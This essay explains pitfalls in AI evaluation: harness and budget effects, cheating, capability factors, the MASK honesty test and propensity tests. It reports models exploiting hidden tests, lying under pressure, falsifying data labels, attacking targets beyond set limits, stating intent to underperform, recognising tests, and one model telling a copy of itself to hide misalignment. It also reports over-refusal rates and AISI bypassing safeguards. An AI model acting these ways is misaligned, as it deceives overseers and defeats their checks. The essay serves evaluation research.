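The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 replaces the coloured-grid puzzles of earlier ARC tests with games. Players aren't told the rules and have to discover what their actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a score of 50% does not mean the model solved half the games.

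OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed this largely to the official harness. Sol reasons privately before each action, and the harness deleted that reasoning afterwards. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

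OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's September 2026 results for a newer model on games outside the public set. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only notes it chose to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction.

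| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. They come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. More spending can't explain that gap, because the maximum-effort run cost less with the adapter ($17,332) than with the standard harness ($26,098).

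Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. The handling of long records may therefore matter a great deal. Testing compaction and preserved reasoning separately would show how much each contributes.

A harness effect this large can make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a large improvement. The other 37 points of the reported gain came from changing the harness.

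### Whether the harness reveals ability or supplies it

The adapter told Astra nothing about the games. The preserved reasoning was Astra's own, and the summaries probably were too, since models normally write their own during compaction. This suggests that the standard harness was hiding an ability Astra already had. Sol's score of only 38.3% with similar settings supports this, because Sol should have come much closer to Astra's score if those settings were enough to solve the games. The comparison is rough, since Sol played the public games in a harness that OpenAI had built.

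However, ARC Prize has a reason to keep the standard harness. It wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It believes a future AGI should manage with the notes it chooses to keep. If deciding what to remember is part of the target ability, a model that keeps poor notes has failed at part of the test, and 62.7% may be a fair score rather than a false negative.

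This position is harder to defend because the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves. Someone who had to play from short notes, without remembering the plan behind them, would presumably do worse too. The adapter matches the human conditions more closely in this respect, though a model that can reread an exact record of its moves has an advantage over most people.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human players could not run code. But Astra wrote the tools itself, whereas a tester who supplied the route-finding program would have given it an understanding of the maze as well as fast calculation.

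Testers can therefore best judge whether a harness supplies ability by looking at what it adds. A hint about strategy or a ready-made solver adds knowledge of the task, while restoring the model's own plans does not. Gundlach and colleagues warn that specialized harnesses may overfit their benchmarks. A tester could check for this by using the same harness on new tasks that require the same ability.

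### Scores that keep rising with the budget

A budget limit can look like a limit on ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores rose when they gave models more tokens than published tests usually allow. The researchers are mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The gains below are averages over six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

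| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

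The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because their usual budgets are already generous.

The largest budgets were for The Last Ones, a simulated network that an agent has to break into and move through in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI result in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. In the data used by McFadyen and colleagues, three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview, a much newer model, had levelled off at a high score. AISI's *More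 compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with 10 million tokens and 55% with 100 million, and its score is still rising when the test stops. If its successes are genuine, 55% is a lower bound on the share of the tasks it can solve. The other 45% include some tasks it can't solve and some it hadn't finished, and the tester doesn't know how many there are of each.

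A flat curve applies to only one way of using the budget, so it is not necessarily an upper bound. OpenAI's playbook reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction. If the harness had instead deleted the information that compaction kept, extra tokens might have achieved little, and a tester could have mistaken the harness's limit for the model's.

Tight budgets affect long tasks most, because agents tend to need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. On AISI's set of smaller cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The higher limit also made the past year's progress look about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

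More computation doesn't always help. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, its preliminary time horizon barely changed. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher reasoning setting and scored 1.0 point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. METR (2026) suggests that a single score at a reasonable budget is enough when a larger budget barely changes the score. When the score keeps rising, the result should show how much it improves as the budget grows.

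### Repeated attempts and the answer key

Extra attempts can also raise a score without any improvement in the answers. If a question counts as solved when any attempt is correct, a model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it within 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰).

McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and gave credit if any of them was correct. In one condition, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option, but feedback still accounts for part of the gain because it lets the model stop once an answer is correct.

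Whether that help is realistic depends on the task. An attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, and a programmer can run the code, but someone asking an expert question usually has no answer key. Even in the condition without feedback, the scorer could credit a correct answer that the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

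*InfoOrgBench* separates producing a good answer from recognizing one. Combining three runs by majority vote raised the score by only 0.5 points, while using the reference answers to pick the best run for each task raised it by 4.5 points. The runs included better answers, but a user without the reference answers would have had trouble identifying them.

### Time horizons and cheating

The errors described so far mostly make models look less able than they are, but cheating can make them look more able. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one METR task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and its estimate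 of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. This choice changes METR's time horizon estimates much more, because the cheating affected some of the longest tasks, which determine the estimate. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data for several of those tasks.

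METR normally counts cheating as failure. This protects against false positives but can create false negatives, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. If the tester has detected all the cheating, the agent's honest success rate on the ten tasks lies between 40% and 70%. Undetected cheating could make even the lower figure too high. METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

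In a less extreme case from the playbook, METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting the tests.

Finding a hidden test suite takes skill and might count as success in a test of hacking, but in a test of whether an agent can write the requested software, it is what Messick would call construct-irrelevant easiness. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. Two harnesses could therefore produce different scores by changing how a model behaves, even if its ability to do the work is the same in both.

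### Three claims that need different tests

To measure the best a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness and largest budget that a capable user could reasonably have. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code, while Gundlach and colleagues suggest trying several harnesses and taking the best result. But the highest of several scores is partly luck, so it is safer to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. Even a low success rate may matter if an attacker can retry cheaply. At $20 per attempt and a 10% chance of success, each success costs $200 on average.

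To compare two models, a tester should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. AISI limited its cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness, knowing this would understate what models could do. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not have calculated their time horizons. Which model scores higher can still depend on the budget. For example, model A could beat model B by 50% to 45% with 1 million tokens but lose by 55% to 70% with 10 million.

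A shared harness can still favour one model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Under the playbook, testers can instead choose a small set of harnesses in advance. If one model wins in all of them, the conclusion is stronger than if it wins in only one. Testers can also check that a harness works by reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes doing this with OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4.

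A test of what users will get should use the product they will use, with an ordinary budget and no answer key, and score the results by the users' standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review repairs written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected many repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. A more realistic test can also produce a higher score, because users can answer an agent's questions and correct its mistakes.

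## Scores that mostly reflect general ability

A model that reads carefully, follows instructions and keeps track of long texts has an advantage on almost any test. A benchmark named after something narrow, such as ethics or honesty, may therefore mainly reflect how well a model's general ability meets the task's demands. Researchers check for this by giving many models many tests and seeing whether the same models do well on all of them.

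### From correlations to a general factor

Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one set of scores that the other set can predict. A correlation of 0.8 therefore accounts for 64% of the variance and leaves 36% unexplained.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Psychologists summarize such patterns with factor analysis, which works roughly as follows for AI models:

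1. Give the same models the same tests, and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Look for a single unobserved quantity, called a factor, that would produce correlations close to these. Each test's correlation with the factor is its loading.
4. Subtract what the factor accounts for, and check whether the correlations that remain require another factor.

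Suppose tests of algebra, history and grammar have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, algebra and history should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests, or 65% on average. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variance. A general capability factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variance in models' scores across many tests.

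Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

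They had also expected four narrower factors, one for each kind of test, but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge. Scores on a set of questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on a set about medicine and health, so the two sets ranked models in almost the same order.

The factor may have been stronger than in people partly because many of the tests were very long, which reduces random error. The six shortest tests had an average correlation of only 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a full set of human intelligence tests, since none measured spatial ability.

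Later results are similar. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. But the number of factors depends on the tests and models. In the earlier *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

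### Model size as a common cause

Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Model size or release date could similarly make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explained only part of the correlation.

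An ordinary factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities, and it produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%. According to Kearns, the dominant factor had mostly reflected size. However, a version that left out size and only converted the scores to a scale like log odds found nearly the same three factors. The dominant factor may therefore have split more because of the change of scale than because the model accounted for size.

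### CogBattery

The benchmarks in these studies are mostly sets of questions with right answers. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) instead tested 54 models with public weights on text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists give to people. It sorted the tasks into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own answers).

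The largest dimension accounted for 39.2% of the variance. It correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, and its share fell to 27.0% when the researchers removed the effect of size from every task. General capability thus predicted scores less well on these tasks than on ordinary benchmarks.

The five groups did not explain much of the rest. Hou and colleagues predicted each model family's score on a task from its general performance on the other 12 tasks, then added its scores on other tasks in the same group. This reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, which could easily be chance, and 14.6% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. There was therefore no good evidence that a label such as "working memory", which described where a task came from, also described a separate ability in the models. Different tasks or models might still show one.

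Some failures persisted in larger models. In one task, the model sees a series of letters and has to say whether the current letter matches the one two places back. On average, models reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. The nine largest models without a built-in thinking mode did no better.

In another task, models had to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B judged 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet low. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B, and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models still chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The bets mostly reflected a preference for a label, an auxiliary demand that remained even when models judged the grammar well.

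Haznitrama and colleagues found another possible exception in a picture test where models complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on it barely correlated with average scores on standard benchmarks (0.09), but their correlation with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the coloured-grid puzzles, was 0.87. Only six models had taken both the picture test and ARC-AGI-2, so the true correlation between those two could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

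### What a common factor leaves open

A general factor can appear even if models have no single mechanism for general intelligence. Suppose there are 50 separate skills, each test uses 10 of them, and more training improves them all. Test scores would correlate strongly even though no skill was common to every test. Models also learn from much of the same text and have similar designs. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of others, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would.

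A shared task demand can also produce a common factor. If every test requires the model to choose a letter from A to D, a model that handles this format badly will do worse on all of them. The factor will then partly measure the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and adding more tests in that format will make the factor look stronger.

Uneven results don't prove that models have separate abilities. A single ability that varies in strength can be enough to pass an easy test but not a demanding one, as in Munakata's account of infants' searches for hidden objects.

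A test that correlates with general capability can still measure something specific. Larger models tend to know more about medicine because they know more about most things, but a medical test still shows whether a model knows the right dose of a drug. The correlation only means that the test ranks models in much the same order as other tests do.

The size of a difference in general capability is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a general index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same. As with IQ, equal differences on the index don't necessarily reflect equal differences in ability.

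### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A company could do this, even unintentionally, by training a larger model and reporting its higher safety score.

They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one capability score, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher score on any benchmark means a safer result, so a positive correlation means that more capable models looked safer.

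| Benchmark | Intended target | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
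| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability more strongly than tests of how models behave do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

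Two measures with the same name can behave very differently. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose that model A is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time:

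- Model A: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Model B: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but A gets a better score because it answers more questions correctly. Across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores, but 0.20 with a measure that only compares confidence with the rate of correct answers.

### Objections to the correlation test

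A safety score can be meaningful even if it correlates highly with general ability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, their users receive fewer false answers. Ren and colleagues can accept this, since they are mainly concerned with where safety researchers should spend their effort. They argue that problems likely to shrink as models improve need less attention than problems that will persist.

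A strong negative correlation also shows that a test overlaps with general capability. Ren and colleagues reasonably consider WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing, because more capable models get worse scores on it. But its correlation with general capability is −0.88, which means it ranks models in nearly the reverse order of capability and is no better than TruthfulQA as evidence of a separate trait.

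Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not guarantee that a benchmark is good. Scores assigned by coin flip would have no correlation with capability on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7.

The correlations can also change. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but the trend reversed with even larger models. The figures from 2024 may therefore not apply to models released in 2026.

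Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing one model before and after applying a safety method, provided the method leaves the model's general capability unchanged. Ren and colleagues agree that this can work, but they doubt that a rule about how to use a benchmark will last once the benchmark becomes popular. They prefer measures that exclude capability by design.

### Holding capability fixed

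Testers can also adjust a safety score for general capability. Suppose a tester plots the scores of many models and finds that the expected safety score is 20 + 0.6 × capability. The last column gives the difference between each model's actual and expected safety scores.

| Model | Capability | Safety score | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 53 | 50 | +3 |
| B | 80 | 71 | 68 | +3 |
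| C | 50 | 65 | 50 | +15 |

Model B scores 18 points higher than model A, but both score 3 points above what their capability predicts, so the gap disappears after controlling for capability. Model C scores lower than B but much higher than its capability predicts. If C's developer had used a new safety method, C's score would be better evidence than B's that such a method worked.

A real adjustment would need a curve, because scores cannot rise above 100%. Epoch AI publishes such curves for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. Each curve gives a model's expected score on one benchmark for a given index value.

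The adjustment depends on how accurately the capability score measures a model's ability. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may have a low index but be very capable in its own field. A model specialized in medicine could therefore do better than expected on a medical safety test only because the index underestimates its medical ability. The adjustment can also remove too much. If a model gives safer advice because it understands the subject better, the improvement is real, but the adjusted score leaves it out. Someone choosing a model for a hospital should care more about the unadjusted score, as long as the test resembles the hospital's work.

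### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA marks an answer wrong if it is false, whether or not the model "knew" better. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that measures accuracy and honesty separately. It has 1,500 examples and works in three main steps:

1. The tester asks a neutral question about a fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
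2. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement, without explicitly telling it to lie.
3. Another model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them.

A model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement contradicts its belief. For example, the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020. A model that believes the rate was 15% and says so under pressure is honest, although its belief is inaccurate. If it believes the correct figure but writes 4% in a press statement, it is accurate but lying.

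The table shows results for five of the models. "Neither" covers evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives lies as a share of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
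| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60), with honesty defined as the share of examples without a lie. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages don't describe the newest ones.

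The honesty score still depends partly on ability. It counts a lie only when a model gives a clear answer that contradicts a consistent belief, so a model without a belief cannot lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least often of all the models in the full results, mainly because it so rarely met these conditions. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases without a belief, the negative correlation between honesty and computation became weaker. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. The evidence that scale does not improve honesty is therefore stronger than the evidence that scale makes it worse.

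The share of lies among clear cases is also an imperfect measure, because it ignores evasive answers. A model that declines to write a false press statement has avoided lying, and a tester may reasonably want to give it credit.

Two checks support the way MASK classifies answers. Human labels agreed with the automated results for 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth, and its replies matched the classification in 83.6% of clear cases. Some false statements may still not have been lies in the ordinary sense, because a model might treat a press statement as its client's words and not its own claim. The scenarios were written so that a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, but the researchers did not separately test whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

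## Safety tests in which nothing harmful happens

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it is free to do otherwise, so the tester gives it an opportunity or a reason to misbehave, as MASK does with lying. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model could do or help someone do, so the tester sets it a hazardous task or a harmless substitute for one. In both kinds of safety test, the reassuring result is that nothing harmful happens.

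That result has several possible explanations, just as a baby may leave a cloth in place for reasons other than not knowing that a toy is under it. More than one explanation in the table can be true at once.

| Explanation | Observations that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model is unable | It fails a harmless task with the same demands, and more capable models do the harmful one |
| It misunderstood | It describes the task or its rules wrongly, or never notices the opportunity |
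| It declined | It refuses openly, and a version trained to refuse less succeeds |
| It recognized the test | Its reasoning mentions a test, and it behaves worse when the signs of testing are gone |
| It is disposed to behave well | It is able and understands the task, shows no sign of recognizing a test, and behaves well in many settings |

### Inability

Suppose an agent in a simulated company has the opportunity to delete a log of its mistakes but leaves it alone. The tester can ask the same agent, with the same tools, to delete an unimportant file of the same kind. If the agent can't do that, the fact that it left the log alone is weak evidence about its disposition.

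Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, measures ability as well as behaviour. In its tests of GPT-5.5, reported in OpenAI's system card for the model, it found low rates of covert action, with one exception. GPT-5.5 also beat the human baseline on every hard sabotage task for which Apollo had human data. Inability is therefore unlikely to explain the low rates, unless the two sets of tasks make different demands.

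Repeating a test with more capable models can also help. OpenAI gave its models 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded at two that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking had both failed. The earlier models may have lacked the ability, or they may have given up too soon, since OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's higher pass rate to persistence. GPT-5.4 Thinking also failed a scenario that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, so 16 failures seem to be weak evidence of inability.

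### Misunderstanding

A tester can check for misunderstanding by asking the model, in a separate run, what the task requires and what the rules forbid. It also matters whether the model noticed its chance to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a browsing test in which a simulated message board contained instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, so failure to find the board does not explain Astra's better result.

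Unclear instructions can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Misunderstanding is only part of the explanation, because Astra often considered the exercise's limits in its reasoning and then went beyond them. The clearer wording also changed what the exercise measured. An explicit rule tests only whether a model obeys it, so a tester who wants to know whether the model works out sensible limits for itself has to leave some unstated.

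### Refusal

A model that refuses a dangerous request hasn't shown whether it could carry out the task, so testers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers. As with cheating, the score depends on how testers treat refusals. If a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 55% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they count as successes.

Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper figure, but it can rise without any gain in ability. If a later model refuses ten of the questions the earlier one got wrong, the figure rises from 75% to 85%, although the number of correct answers is the same.

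Testing a version of the model that refuses less gives better evidence of ability. It matters whether refusals are the only thing preventing harm, because users may find ways around them. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious query OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

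### Recognizing the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually look for it in the chain of thought, so they miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5's reasoning showed it in 27.7% of samples at the first of these settings. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

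OpenAI suggests treating a test much like a contaminated one when the model reasons about grading or monitoring during it. The model may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real.

One way to estimate the effect is to exclude the runs that show awareness. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks from its internal use, and an automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra showed awareness more often (9.6% of tasks, against 2.8%), but it still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness. Awareness that appears in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness could.

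Awareness of being evaluated does not always change the result. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that stated an intention to underperform on coding tasks and then wrote correct code. It suggests that having to produce a working program makes such an intention harder to carry out.

After testing Sol, METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable propensities, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents including attempts by a model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that tests before release cannot establish whether a model is behaving better or evading detection without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

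### A disposition to behave well

To show that a model is disposed to behave well, a tester has to make the other explanations unlikely and run the test often enough to catch rare misbehaviour. In a simulated research task from Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the task 100 times would see no falsified labels 84% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if a model never misbehaves in n runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 runs.

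Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Astra never falsified data in these runs, although at the earlier rate it would have done so about 34 times. Astra may not have taken the harm into account in the original runs, or the explanation may have worked as a warning. Either way, its good behaviour depended partly on an explanation that a real user might leave out.

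### Why the errors have unequal costs

Underrating a model in a grammar test leads to a mistaken conclusion about language. If a safety test underrates a dangerous ability, a company can end up releasing the model without the safeguards it needs. Overrating the ability can lead to needless restrictions, but these are usually less harmful and easier to reverse.

If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when:

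p × cost of an unsafe release > (1 − p) × cost of a needless restriction

Suppose an unsafe release would be 20 times as bad as a needless restriction. Restriction is then better whenever the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, that chance was 39% after the model failed a test with heavy demands and 9.5% after it failed one with fewer demands, so neither failure would justify an unrestricted release. Starting from the same 50%, a failure would justify one only if more than 95% of able models pass the test. The factor of 20 is invented, and people who disagree about it can reasonably reach different decisions from the same result.

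Always assuming the worst can also block legitimate uses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking refused about 30% of a set of harmless biology requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%. On severe requests, the share of safe responses fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. OpenAI's outside cybersecurity advisers argued that people should still be able to use models for authorized work such as finding and fixing flaws in their own software.

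Cheating can also inflate a model's score, and a regulator that trusted the score could restrict the model for an ability it doesn't have. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it.

### AI help for novices in a laboratory

A written biology test leaves out the person who would have to act on the model's answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested such people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 (77 people).

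Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. Everyone first took a safety course and a four-hour course on using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous answers, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the outcome.

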